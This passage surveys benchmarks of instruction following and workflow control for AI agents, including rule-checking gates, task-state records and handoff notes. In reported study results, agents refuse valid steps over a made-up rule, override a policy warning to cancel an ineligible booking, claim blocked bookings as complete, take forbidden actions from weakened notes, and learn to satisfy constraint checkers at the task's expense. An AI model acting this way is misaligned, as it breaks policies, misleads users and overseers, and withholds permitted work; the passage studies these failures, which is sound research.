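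*Ask, Fail, Repeat* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents Meeseeks, a text-only benchmark that does make models deal with their own mistakes. After each response, the model learns which requirements it failed and why, then tries again, for up to three turns. OpenAI's o3-mini with high reasoning met every requirement in 58.3% of its first responses and 78.1% of its third. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 35.9% to 66.1%, and its reasoning version from 48.2% to 69.7%, so most of the advantage from reasoning disappeared once the model had feedback. Agents seldom get feedback this good; the shop's database, for example, doesn't flag a mistaken cancellation.

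The table compares these tests on the four features that the word "static" tends to run together.

| Test | Several turns | State outside the text | Branch on a fact found during the task | Own errors carry forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench | No | No | No | No |
| ComplexBench | No | No | No, the prompt settles each condition | No |
| Multi-IF | Yes | No | No | Little, as the user's messages are fixed |
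| StructFlowBench | Yes, prewritten | No | No | No |
| ComplexIF | Yes, prewritten | No | No | No |
| Meeseeks | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The third column is the same all the way down. None of these tests gives the model anything to change except the conversation.

### Real agents' instructions, one response each

AGENTIF moves closer to agent work by using instructions from real agents. Qi and colleagues took 40 of their 50 agents, including Cursor and Manus, from public code and 10 from industrial systems. They combined each agent's standing instructions with about 20 user requests, which GPT-4o drafted and people rewrote. The resulting 707 instructions average 1,723 words, against about 40 in IFEval, and the longest has 15,630.

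The team classified every constraint by what it governs (format, meaning or tool use) and by how the instructions present it (plainly, through an example or with a condition). They wrote a check for each constraint, using a program, a language model or both. The grader leaves out any constraint whose condition doesn't apply.

Models most often failed constraints that involved conditions or tools. GPT-4o satisfied 58.0% of the plain constraints, 43.2% of those about tools and 35.1% of those with conditions. It had scored 87.0% on IFEval. When an instruction was longer than 6,000 words, models almost never satisfied all of its constraints.

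Qi and colleagues then ran an experiment that would be hard to do inside a workflow. A model can fail a conditional constraint because it misjudges the condition or because it can't do what the constraint requires. To separate these causes, they took the failed cases from four models, deleted the "if" part so that the constraint always applied, and ran the prompts again. More than 30% of the failures became successes, which suggested that the model had misjudged the condition in those cases. The estimate is probably somewhat high, because any small change to a prompt can turn a failure into a success by chance. Running the same prompts with an unrelated edit would show how often that happens. Still, the experiment shows the main advantage of scoring by constraint, which is that a researcher can change one rule and leave everything else alone.

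The AGENTIF paper also sorts 50 tool errors from each of the four models. The most common errors were using a tool that the instructions prohibited and omitting one that they required, and the reasoning models omitted required tools more often. Although these errors resemble workflow failures, AGENTIF scores only one response to each instruction. It can show that a model chose the wrong tool call given the context it had, but it has no database to return an unexpected answer, so it can't show what the model would have done next. The models it tested also date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models follow such instructions.

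### Scoring each rule while an agent works

Two benchmarks from 2026 keep the rule-by-rule scoring but apply it in a working environment. Both test coding agents, which read and edit a software project's files, run commands and respond to a user over many turns. The benchmarks therefore have all four features and are workflow tests by the definition used here, but their scores describe individual rules, like those of a constraint test.

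*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) starts from a problem that affects nearly every test of instruction following. An agent that follows a rule might have done the same thing without it. If a shop tells its agent to be polite to customers, a polite email does not show that the instruction had any effect.

A team at ByteDance assembled a library of 642 rules, drawing on instruction files in public software projects, and placed 302 of them across 60 multi-turn coding tasks. A rule could appear in the developer's system prompt, the description of a tool or reusable skill, a project file, or the user's message. Each task contains 25 to 35 rules, of which 10 to 27 can receive a verdict, because some never become relevant. In total, 256 rules received at least one verdict. Twelve models attempted every task three times, for a total of 2,160 runs.

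To find out what models do by default, the researchers reran tasks with a rule withheld, using nine models. If at least five agreed in their behavior, that behavior counted as the default. They could recover this kind of evidence for 287 rules, and the other labels come from earlier curation or have no recorded origin. They then calculated two scores:

Acc = rules followed / all verdicts

AP-Acc = against-default rules followed / all verdicts on against-default rules

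All twelve models scored lower on against-prior accuracy (AP-Acc), which counts only rules that go against a model's defaults, than on all rules together. Claude Opus 4.7 led both measures, following 85.9% of all rules and 78.6% of the against-default ones. GPT-5.5 came second overall with 83.1%, but fell behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 on against-default rules, 77.0% to 78.5%. The gap between the two scores ranged from 3.6 to 7.4 points and averaged 5.81.

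That average understates the difference between the two kinds of rule, because Acc includes the against-default rules too. They make up 19,449 of the 37,616 verdicts, or about 52%. If the other 48% pull the overall score up by 5.81 points, models must follow them about

5.81 / 0.48 ≈ 12 points

more often. Some of this may have another cause, since rules that go against a model's habits may also be harder to carry out. And a majority of nine models doesn't fix the default of each one, so a few models will have received credit for habits after all. The other side of the result is easy to overlook. Models followed between 66% and 79% of the rules that they would probably have broken if nobody had stated them, so most of their obedience was not coincidence.

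The main weakness of Harness-IF is its judge, GPT-5.2, which was involved in 86.8% of the verdicts. An earlier check, which used a slightly different voting procedure, found 69.0% agreement with human graders. When another model replaced GPT-5.2 as judge, the two agreed on only 62.1% of 116 verdicts, which is little better than chance given the base rates. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, and neighboring models in the ranking are too close to separate. The main finding, that models do worse on against-default rules, is more reliable. It also held for all twelve models on the 5,013 verdicts that programs settled without a judge, with an average gap of 13.09 points.

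Huang and colleagues could also see what kind of rule agents broke. Of the 8,440 failures, 77.1% were failures to do something a rule required, such as running a check after making a change. This is mostly because there were so many such rules, since agents broke 23.8% of them and 20.8% of the rules that prohibited or limited something. Agents did worst on rules about the form of the output, at 70.9%, so the kind of constraint that IFEval made familiar was still the hardest, even in long coding tasks.

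A separate pilot with nine older models tested which rule an agent would follow when contradictory rules appeared in different places. Rules in system prompts, project files and user messages tied for first, followed by those in tool descriptions and then skill descriptions. The pilot covered only four pairs of conflicting rules, so this order may not hold generally. If it does, a shop that states its approval rule only in the return tool's description has put it in one of the weaker places.

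### All the checks or most of them

*OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to measure whether an agent follows the rules around a coding task separately from whether it solves the task. The benchmark has 217 tasks in 34 environments and runs them in three commercial harnesses: Claude Code, Kilo and Droid. A bug fix can pass every software test even if the agent ignored the project's naming rules or used a tool it should have avoided. OctoBench therefore gives each task a checklist, averaging about 33 items per task and 7,098 in total.

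To write the checklists, the team had an agent based on GPT-5.1 attempt every task 16 times. GPT-5.1 then proposed yes/no checks from the records of those runs, and people reviewed the combined list with GPT-5.1's help. This method can find rules that take effect only partway through a task, such as a reminder that the harness inserts after a certain action. Three language models judge each new attempt from its full trajectory. On a sample of about 200 checks, two human experts agreed with each other 91.0% of the time and with the language-model judge 81.5% of the time on average.

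The eight models passed between 79.75% and 85.64% of the checks on an average task. Strict success, which requires passing every check, ranged from 9.66% to 28.11%. Claude Opus 4.5 was best on both measures. Ding and colleagues present this as a gap between following individual rules and succeeding at the task as a whole, but both scores come from the same checklist. The gap is therefore between passing most of the checks and passing all of them, as with IFEval's two scores. Separating the two abilities would require measuring how often an agent wrote working code while breaking a rule, which neither score does.

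The strict scores are also higher than they look. If Claude Opus 4.5 had an independent 85.64% chance of passing each of 33 checks, it would pass all of them with probability

0.8564³³ ≈ 0.006,

or less than 1% of the time. It did so on 28% of tasks. Its failures must therefore cluster, with many in some tasks and none in others. That is better news for a developer than the average suggests, since it may be possible to find out what the bad tasks have in common.

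Scores varied widely between harnesses. Claude Opus 4.5 passed every check on 40.17% of tasks in Droid, 28.39% in Claude Code and 20.00% in Kilo. The mix of tasks may differ between harnesses, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the software. But the ranking of the models also changed, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 third of eight in Claude Code and seventh in Kilo. A constraint test that sends the prompt straight to the model can't detect these differences between harnesses.

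Ding and colleagues also told four models which checks they had failed and let them try again. Strict success rose by 7 to 17 points. Some of that gain may come from having a second attempt, but the result suggests that agents often break rules they are able to follow. Developers can also act on a failure when they know which rule the agent broke.

### IFEval and IFBench in 2026

IFEval no longer separates strong models. Xu and colleagues describe frontier models as near perfect on it, citing technical reports from 2024 and 2025 that predate all the current models. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that even some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80%.

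IFBench was built to check a suspicion that developers had trained models on IFEval's 25 constraint types. It has 300 prompts in the same format as IFEval's, but with 58 new constraint types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%. Much of what looked like a general ability to follow precise instructions therefore came from practice on a short list of them.

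IFBench's constraints are still difficult for 2026 models. Xu and colleagues used 54 of its 58 constraint types in ComplexIF, where the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied every constraint in 48.4% of the tasks. The average for 14 models was 25.1%. ComplexIF puts the constraints into conversations and sometimes combines three of them, so these figures aren't IFBench scores. Seven open models tested on both benchmarks scored about twice as high on IFBench.

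Goldstein and colleagues report scores for more recent models on their own test, LIFT-Bench, which asks a model to write a document on a given topic. In most of its tasks, each constraint applies to one section, such as writing the history section in German. In the rest, which they call flat, every constraint applies to the whole document, as in IFEval. The scores below are weighted shares of the constraints satisfied, so they are more lenient than strict success.

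| Model | Constraints on one section | Constraints on the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

GPT-5 nano, a small model, is far behind on the first kind of task but matches or beats three of the larger models on the second. A "constraint score" evidently doesn't measure a single ability. The judge that scored the content requirements had an F1 score of only 0.73 against human graders, so small differences in the table mean little.

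LIFT-Bench also scores whether the document covers what the user asked for, which IFEval and IFBench do not. Coverage matters because developers use the same checking programs to train models, rewarding any response that passes. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model this way, its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, which compares the general quality of responses, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The model had learned to prioritize the constraint over the task. A shop that chose its refund agent by IFEval score alone might get one that writes emails of the required length but doesn't answer the customer.

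A near-ceiling score is still of some use because it rules out the simplest explanation of a failure, that the model can't read a plain instruction and carry it out. Suppose a model scores 99% on IFEval, but its refund emails keep breaking the shop's limit of 200 words. The model can obey this kind of limit, so the developer should look at where the instruction appears, what else competes with it, and whether the harness still includes it when the agent writes the email. If the model had scored 60%, the developer couldn't rule out that it is simply unable to follow the limit.

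How much the score rules out depends on the size and variety of the test. Even 541 perfect responses would only establish, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/541, or 0.6%, on prompts of the same kind. That bound may not hold for other kinds of prompts, as IFBench showed. For the $500 rule, a developer would learn more from an inexpensive constraint test of 50 short prompts about approvals, with different prices and wordings, than from any public benchmark.

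### A rule that has to last

Such prompts, however many are run, can't show whether the agent will still follow the rule later in a task. A refund agent might read the policy at the start, answer questions about delivery for thirty turns, look up three orders and deal with a tool that keeps failing before it reaches the point where it should ask a manager. In the test, the model saw the rule and the price side by side in a short prompt and answered "request approval" 50 times out of 50. Here, the rule is thousands of words back, the price is in an earlier tool result, and nobody is asking what the next step should be.

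ComplexIF's steady results over ten turns are mildly reassuring, but its constraints concerned the wording of a final reply, and the model had taken no actions. Xu et al. themselves point to SEQUOR, a test in which accuracy fell over the course of 50-turn conversations. Huang et al. and Ding et al. had to build environments and run agents in them to find out whether the agents followed their rules while working.

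## The case for keeping the workflow in software and not in the model

A shop can program its return tool to reject any refund above $500 unless the database contains a manager's approval. Then, even if the agent fails to follow the rule after thirty turns, no large refund will go out without approval. Many engineers would go further and have software track the whole workflow, including which steps are done and which may come next. On this view, it is most useful to test the model and software together, since the customer deals with the complete system.

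*XFlow* (Li, Peng et al., 2026) argues that developers leave too many rules in the prompt, where the model has to read, remember and apply them again at every step, even though a program could check them. The paper proposes leaving reading, writing and judgment to the model and moving whatever a program can state exactly into the harness. In its system, a model's output starts as a proposed value. It becomes validated once it passes checks on its form, and committed once it meets any further condition, such as a person's approval. Only committed values can affect later steps.

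Tests of XFlow on τ³-bench, a later version of τ-bench, recorded both whether the agent completed the task and whether it obeyed the policy. DeepSeek-V4-Flash on its own completed 99.1% of the telecom tasks, but it completed only 63.1% while also obeying the policy. With XFlow, both figures were 100%. In one airline task, a customer wanted to correct a passenger's name, and the agent asked her to confirm a date of birth. Without XFlow, the agent took her answer as permission to change the booking. With XFlow, it waited until she had agreed to the change itself, though the final records were the same in both cases.

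Some of this gain is built in, because the harness enforces the same policy that the compliance score checks. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, showed no gain on retail tasks, where the share it completed in compliance with the policy stayed at 63.2%.

### How engines and gates work

A workflow engine, such as Temporal or Apache Airflow, runs a process that its developer has laid out in advance. It records which steps have finished and starts a new one only when the steps it depends on are complete. For a refund, the engine would look up the order, read the shipping status and take the branch for shipped orders. It would call the model only for language tasks, such as interpreting the complaint or writing the email.

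A gate leaves the choice of action to the model but checks each action before it takes effect. Suppose the careless agent tries to cancel order 4417:

1. The model writes a tool call to cancel the order.
2. The harness sends the call to the gate instead of straight to the tool.
3. The gate looks up the rules for cancellations and reads the order's current record, which lists it as shipped.
4. Shipped orders can't be cancelled, so the gate returns an error with the reason and the database stays as it was.
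5. The model reads the error and chooses again. If it tries to open a return, the gate looks for the manager's approval in the same way.
6. When a call passes, the tool runs and the harness records the result for later checks.

Checking an agent's actions in software takes little computation. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a gate, compiled from a written policy, that takes about three microseconds per decision. Using a language model to check the actions instead made no significant difference to task success but required 347 extra model calls over 250 simulated conversations.

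Software can also narrow the agent's options before it starts. In *Agent WARPP* (Mazzolenis and Zhang, 2025), the harness first looks up the customer's data. While the customer proves their identity, a separate agent deletes the branches and tools that don't apply. The refund agent would receive a workflow for shipped orders, with no cancellation tool. This can greatly simplify a task, because a workflow with n decisions and b options at each has up to bⁿ paths. Ten yes-or-no decisions allow up to 1,024 paths, and settling six of them in advance leaves at most 16. The risk is that the separate agent deletes the correct path, either by mistake or because the data changes afterward, such as when an order ships during the conversation.

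### One record, four levels of control

Developers usually test such systems as a whole, so it is hard to tell which part helps. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) kept the model and the task rules fixed and varied only how strongly a record of the task's state affected the agent. Their agent manages a purchasing project with steps such as obtaining an insurance certificate and placing the main equipment order. In 44 messages, a scripted user asks for steps out of order, cancels one, changes some prerequisites and brings up finished work.

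They represent the project as a task-state machine

G = (V, E, σ, α).

V is the set of steps. E is the set of prerequisites, in which a pair (u, v) means that step v requires step u. The function σ gives every step a status:

- **Cancelled:** the user has called the step off.
- **Done:** there is a verified record that the agent carried it out.
- **Blocked:** at least one of its prerequisites is not done.
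- **To do:** none of these applies.

Finally, α contains any finished steps that the user has explicitly ordered the agent to repeat. Depending on a step's status, the agent should carry out a to-do step exactly once, confirm a done step, explain what a blocked step is waiting for, or decline a cancelled one. A step becomes done only when the agent issues a valid receipt, even if the agent has already claimed to have finished it. The receipt combines the step's code with the work-order number in the user's current message.

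The agent worked under four conditions. In the transcript condition, it had only the project plan and the conversation so far. In the checklist condition, it also received an accurate list of every step's status with each message. In the directive condition, software identified the step the user meant and added an instruction, such as to do the step now or not to redo it. In the enforcement condition, the agent received the same instruction, and a gate rejected any receipt for a step that was cancelled, blocked or already done.

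### When a finished step comes up again

In one run, the agent obtained the delivery insurance certificate at turn 15. At turn 20, the user asked it to sort out the delivery insurance and gave a new work-order number, but didn't ask it to redo anything. Under the plan, each step was to happen once, and the agent was to simply confirm finished work if it came up again.

With the transcript alone, Qwen3-235B booked the certificate a second time. With the checklist, it wrote that the step was already done, then booked it again. With a directive, it confirmed the earlier receipt and booked nothing. It did the same in the enforcement condition, so the gate had nothing to block. A refund agent that repeated a completed step in this way might pay a customer twice when they had only asked about the status of their refund.

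To find out why this happens, Zhang and colleagues replayed 248 such moments from the transcript condition. The agent repeated the finished step in 52 of them, and in 42 of those its reply never mentioned that the step was done. It checked that the prerequisites were complete and went ahead without checking whether anyone still needed the step.

Keeping the agent's own earlier receipt in the history was the best protection against redoing a step. In repeated samples from the same moments, the agent redid the step 21% of the time with the receipt intact, 36% when the researchers rewrote it as ordinary prose, and 79% when they deleted it. A harness that summarizes old turns to save space could therefore cause the agent to redo steps.

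The table gives strict success on projects with ten steps, with 128 runs in each cell.

| Condition | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each reply | Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Directives | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Enforcement | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

When the larger model ran without reasoning, an accurate record helped it much less than an instruction based on that record. The last increase, from 0.84 to 0.98, is less certain because the main scoring counted a step as carried out even when the agent declined the request but quoted the step's code and the new work-order number. When Zhang and colleagues stopped counting such cases, the four scores became 0.50, 0.79, 0.90 and 0.98, and the gap between directives and enforcement was no longer statistically significant.

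### What reasoning changes

Reasoning before each reply helped the larger model catch most of these mistakes itself. Across 128 runs with only the transcript, wrongly repeated steps fell from 70 to 17. No difference between neighboring conditions in that column is statistically significant. On projects with 15 steps and more prerequisites, the checklist still raised success from 0.63 to 0.88, but enforcement did no better than directives (0.93 against 0.95).

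In most of the remaining failures under enforcement, the agent didn't take a step it should have taken. In an earlier set of runs, the reasoning model sometimes refused a valid step because of a rule it had made up, such as a clause saying the project had been terminated. The gate couldn't help, since it can block an action but can't make the agent take one. The computer scientist Fred Schneider proved in 2000 that a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce only rules that forbid an event. The refund shop's gate can ensure that no large refund goes out without approval, but not that the customer ever gets their money. A workflow engine can start the payment itself if its developer foresaw the case.

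A clearer prompt can also prevent some of the errors that the gate prevents. With reasoning and only the transcript, DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded in 16 of 32 runs without the passage about doing each step once, and in all 32 with it. The sample is small, but the result weakens the general claim that a model can't be trusted to track this kind of state. The case for enforcement in software is strongest for weaker models and for mistakes that are unacceptable even if rare.

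### When a gate helps and when it hurts

A gate depends on correct information. In the directive and enforcement conditions, the software used a language model to match each message to a step. The matching was almost perfect with the standard wording of the requests. When another model reworded them, the software matched 29 of 1,216 messages in the enforcement condition to the wrong step, for instance by confusing "the major equipment acquisition" with a neighboring equipment step. These errors reduced success from 1.00 to 0.78. With directives alone, success fell from 0.92 to 0.58, while the transcript and checklist conditions showed no significant change. An agent reading the same request in the transcript usually interpreted it correctly, but an incorrect directive indicated that the work was already done.

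Blocked actions can also mislead the user. Qwen3.6-35B described 70 of 86 blocked bookings as complete, because the gate reported each rejection only on the next turn. When the gate reported rejections immediately and let the agent rewrite its reply, the agent described none of 89 blocked bookings as complete. Without this change, a shop's database could be correct while a customer waits for a refund that was never issued.

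Zhang and colleagues also tested a gate on airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. These tasks suit a gate well because, as *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) explains, the benchmark separates tools that only read data from tools that change it, and in many tasks the right response is to refuse. A language model turned the airline's policy into 16 rules, and the gate checked every change against them.

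For Qwen3-235B, the gate raised success on a single attempt from 0.39 to 0.54 (95% confidence interval for the gain, 4 to 26 points). Showing the agent the relevant state raised it to 0.52, and a warning that the agent could override, to 0.49. These three scores are too close to rank, but the methods differed more in how many forbidden changes got through: 26 with no help, 8 with warnings, 4 with the state shown and none with the gate. In one case, the agent overrode a warning and cancelled an ineligible booking as a "goodwill gesture" because the customer said that a colleague had promised it.

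The same gate made no clear difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which scored 0.73 without it and 0.755 with it. This smaller model broke one of the rules in only 7 of 200 runs. Its usual mistakes were choosing the wrong flight or payment method for a change the policy allowed, and no eligibility rule would catch those.

In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, there was even less for a gate on the agent's tools to block. Qwen3-235B made changes outside the expected solution in 54% of 114 runs, often by switching on roaming, but every change was permitted. Telecom customers also have to carry out some steps themselves, as *PolicyGuide* (2026) points out, and the gate cannot control those.

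Turning a policy into rules can also introduce errors. The 16 rules blocked none of the 49 changes in the benchmark's reference solutions, but a fresh set that Zhang and colleagues generated from the same document, using an earlier version of the rule format, blocked 10 of them. The shop would need to test its gate against known correct refunds before relying on it.

Enforcement is harder in PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent remembers to do something when a cue appears. Over a simulated week of 80 steps, the agent has 83 planned tasks and must select each one at the right time. About half of the cues appear in short passages of text, and the agent has to find the others by checking a clock or another source. In the shop, a comparable rule would be to update a customer's address when they mention having moved. A gate can check whether the address has already been updated, but it needs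 a model to judge whether "the new place is still full of boxes" counts as a cue.

The main score is an F1 score for the tasks the agent selected, like the one FlowBench uses for tool calls. Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.63 with the transcript, 0.72 with a checklist, and 0.55 with a gate that blocked every task whose cue the software hadn't recognized. That gate blocked about 22 choices per run, of which about 17 were correct. A gate that blocked only completed or cancelled tasks scored 0.66. Qwen3-235B also did best with the checklist, scoring 0.77, compared with 0.70 and 0.72 with the gates. All of these runs used the same simulated week, so they are better evidence of how this kind of failure happens than of how common it is.

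### What the score of a gated system measures

To check their scoring, Zhang and colleagues wrote a memoryless policy that carries out whatever the latest message requests. It scored 1.00 behind a gate with a perfect record of the project, and 0.99 when the gate used a record that a language model had compiled from the plan. The gate let valid requests through and stopped the rest, so the policy did not have to check them.

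A perfect score here is therefore no evidence that the model can control a workflow. The two Qwen models also both scored 0.98 behind the gate, though their scores differed with the transcript alone. This is partly because the user in the test asks for each step, so the agent never has to decide what to do next. A policy with no memory would do badly on a task where it had to ask for a missing order number and use the answer three turns later.

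The more of the task the gate handles, the less a system's score reflects the model itself. On the airline tasks, Qwen3-235B scored 0.54 and Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.755 with the same gate. The gap remained because the gate's rules didn't cover most of the models' other mistakes.

The same problem applies to harnesses without gates, as OctoBench's changing rankings suggested. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines an agent as a model paired with a harness, and a benchmark score belongs to the pair. In *OfficePrism* (2026), ten models each attempted a set of office tasks in five harnesses under two set-ups. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 8.6 percentage points, and the largest was 15.4. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that Claude beat GPT on a set of command-line tasks in one harness and lost in three others, by as much as 30 points.

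These differences don't mean that the harness usually matters more than the model. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared results across many benchmarks and found that the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) notes that researchers often run each combination only once, so some apparent harness effects may be due to chance. It also cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, a gap that has little to do with how well the harness manages a workflow.

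A shop choosing a complete refund system should test it with the gate on. A developer choosing a model to put behind the gate also needs to know how often the model tries something forbidden, which the gate's log shows. On the airline tasks, the gate blocked calls in 24 of 100 runs by Qwen3-235B and in 10 of 200 by Qwen3.6-35B. Reporting those figures beside the success rate would give readers much of the information about the model that the gate hides.

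### Decisions that a gate cannot make

Some decisions don't depend on facts that a program can look up. An engineer supervising a long coding job has to judge whether the tests so far are convincing, which problem to tackle next and when to stop. *LoopArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this kind of judgment. The model under test is the Controller, which has no coding tools. A separate Worker, Qwen3.7-Plus in the main experiment, writes the code. After each round, a Reporter summarizes the work, the evidence that it is correct and any open problems. The Controller then gives the Worker its next assignment, asks for a check or ends the run.

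One part of LoopArena tests single decisions with 160 questions, each with four possible assignments. To find the right answers, LoopArena ran all four options twice from the same point and kept a question only if the same option won both times. The six Controllers chose correctly between 43% and 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The main part has 80 full coding tasks, each attempted three times. The Worker succeeded in 27.50% of attempts with no Controller, 31.25% when a fixed program simply restated the goal after every round, and 24.17% to 36.25% with the various Controllers. GPT-5.5 was the best Controller, but its 5-point lead over the fixed program is within the margin of error, which is about 8 points if the attempts are independent. Its runs also cost $34.68 each on average, compared with $9.47 for the fixed program.

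LoopArena identifies decisions that a gate can't make, but provides only weak evidence that these models make them better than a simple loop does. A poor choice of Controller may hurt more than a good one helps. With GLM 5.2 as Controller, the Worker succeeded less often than it did alone.

Judgment also matters when one agent passes work to another. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* using simulated office tasks. In one example, a reviewer finds that a vendor summary can't go out because it lacks security approval. The note to the next agent mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges the gap and asks to send the summary.

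The team compared several ways of writing such notes. When the note stated the blocker directly, no agent took a forbidden action. Leaving the approval for the next agent to deal with weakened 76.7% of the blockers, and agents chose a forbidden action in 60.8% of runs. Repeated summarizing weakened 97.2% of the blockers but led to forbidden actions in only 31.9% of runs. These rates are better evidence that such failures can happen than of how often they do, because the researchers designed the conditions to weaken the notes and told the receiving agents not to stop for mere caveats.

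In another experiment, Sun and colleagues gave 64 of these notes, nearly all of them damaged, to two receiving agents. The agents took forbidden actions 85.2% of the time. That rate fell to zero when the full blocker was restored, including the instruction to stop, the missing condition, who could resolve it and what to do in the meantime. Telling the agents to check for authorization, without changing the notes, cut the rate to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the notes still failed to preserve the blocker. A test that checked only the agents' actions would pass most of those runs, even though another agent could later read the same note and send the summary.

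A gate on the sending tool would stop that agent too, provided the missing approval was recorded in a database and not just in the note. But a person or a model first has to recognize that a remark such as "security hasn't looked at this yet" is a reason to stop, and then record it there. In all 1,296 runs of the main experiment, the reviewer had already identified the blocker correctly, so the study doesn't measure how often a model would miss it.

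## Do constraint scores predict workflow scores?

A shop choosing a model to put behind its refund gate could run every candidate through a workflow test, but constraint scores are easier to get, and developers often publish them. If the models that do well on constraint tests also do well on workflow tests, the shop could choose by constraint score, even though constraint tests don't require a model to look up an order. The argument about histories showed only that a model could score well on one kind of test and poorly on the other, so we need data to find out whether this happens.

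### Most benchmarks put models in a similar order

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the scores themselves and compares only the order in which two tests place the same models. If dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks, and there are n models, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

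Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, calculated the correlation (ρ) between each pair of 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. (Its notes also give the number as 15.) At that correlation, if two models are chosen at random, the one that scores higher on one test also scores higher on the other about three times in four. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two math tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A coding test therefore predicts how models rank on a math test almost as well as another math test does. Epoch's categories were math, coding, reasoning and "other", so these figures only suggest how closely constraint and workflow scores might correlate.

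Principal component analysis examines the same pattern by treating each model as a point whose coordinates are its scores on dozens of benchmarks. The first principal component is the direction in which the points spread out most, written as a weighted sum of the scores. The second is the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining spread. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component held about half the variance, and its weights were all positive, so a model high on this component tends to do well on all the benchmarks. Many models lacked scores on many benchmarks, and Epoch filled those gaps with estimates from the closest matches in the data, which may have made the pattern look tidier than it is.

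Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, come closer to the comparison the shop needs. They ran a factor analysis, a related method that looks for hidden abilities behind a set of scores, on 156 models and ten benchmarks, including IFBench and τ²-bench. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. A benchmark's loading is its correlation with that factor, and the loadings were 0.861 for IFBench and 0.818 for τ²-bench. If the factor is all that the two tests have in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings:

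0.861 × 0.818 ≈ 0.70.

This is an estimate from the loadings, not a direct measurement. It suggests that across a wide range of models, constraint scores predict workflow scores about as well as scores on one benchmark usually predict scores on another.

### Why years of progress raise almost every correlation

When the models being compared come from different years, constraint scores can correlate with workflow scores because newer models tend to do better on both. That correlation doesn't show that constraint scores predict workflow scores among models from the same year. Similarly, among children aged four to fourteen, those with bigger feet read better because they are older and have had more schooling, but shoe size is almost useless for predicting reading among ten-year-olds.

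Suppose that a model's constraint score is T + A and its workflow score is T + B. T is the general level of models at the time of its release, while A and B are its own particular strengths, which have nothing to do with each other or with T. If A and B vary equally, the correlation across all models is

var(T) / (var(T) + var(A)).

Suppose a model's constraint score is T + A and its workflow score is T + B, where T depends only on release date, and A and B vary independently of T and of each other. If T has a standard deviation of 20 points and A and B each have one of 10 points, the correlation between the two scores is 400/500, or 0.8. Among models released at the same time, T is constant and the correlation is zero. A correlation of 0.8 across several years could therefore come from two separate abilities that developers improved over the same period.

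Epoch AI warns that one of its own benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), a range so wide that the models will rank in the same order on almost any test. Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the common factors researchers extract from benchmark scores often just reflect each model's parameter count.

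Benchmark scores agree less when only strong models are compared. *IFMTBench* (2026) tests whether models follow instructions while translating. Over 15 models, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 with IFEval and 0.87 with IFBench. Among the top eight models, the correlations fell to 0.65 and 0.55, and with so few models neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. About 20 of the 28 possible pairs of these models were still in the same order on IFMTBench and IFBench. Some of the drop is automatic, because picking the top eight narrows the range of ability, but a team choosing among good models faces the same narrow range. Since all three benchmarks test instruction following, a constraint score can evidently be a mediocre guide even to another test of that skill.

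The analysis by Haznitrama and colleagues implies that if a single general-ability factor is all that IFBench and τ²-bench share, then among models at the same level on that factor, a higher IFBench score is no reason to expect a higher τ²-bench score. About a third of the variance in τ²-bench scores lies outside the factor (1 − 0.818² ≈ 0.33), and a team choosing between two equally capable models would be trying to predict that third. A one-factor model is a simplification, so the two scores could still be weakly related among such models.

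### Signs of a separate skill at agent tasks

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis is some evidence that agent work draws on a separate ability. It gives large positive weights to benchmarks in which a model does office work in a simulated company, operates a computer or plays the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights to benchmarks of video understanding, visual prediction and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, which is why the analysis has "Claudiness" in its title, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

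Epoch compared the components with those from random data of the same shape and found the second only borderline significant. That component could reflect one company's priorities more than a natural division between abilities. Epoch offers two possible explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability drives every score. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Epoch takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. If that explanation is right, a developer could raise a model's constraint scores without improving its handling of refunds.

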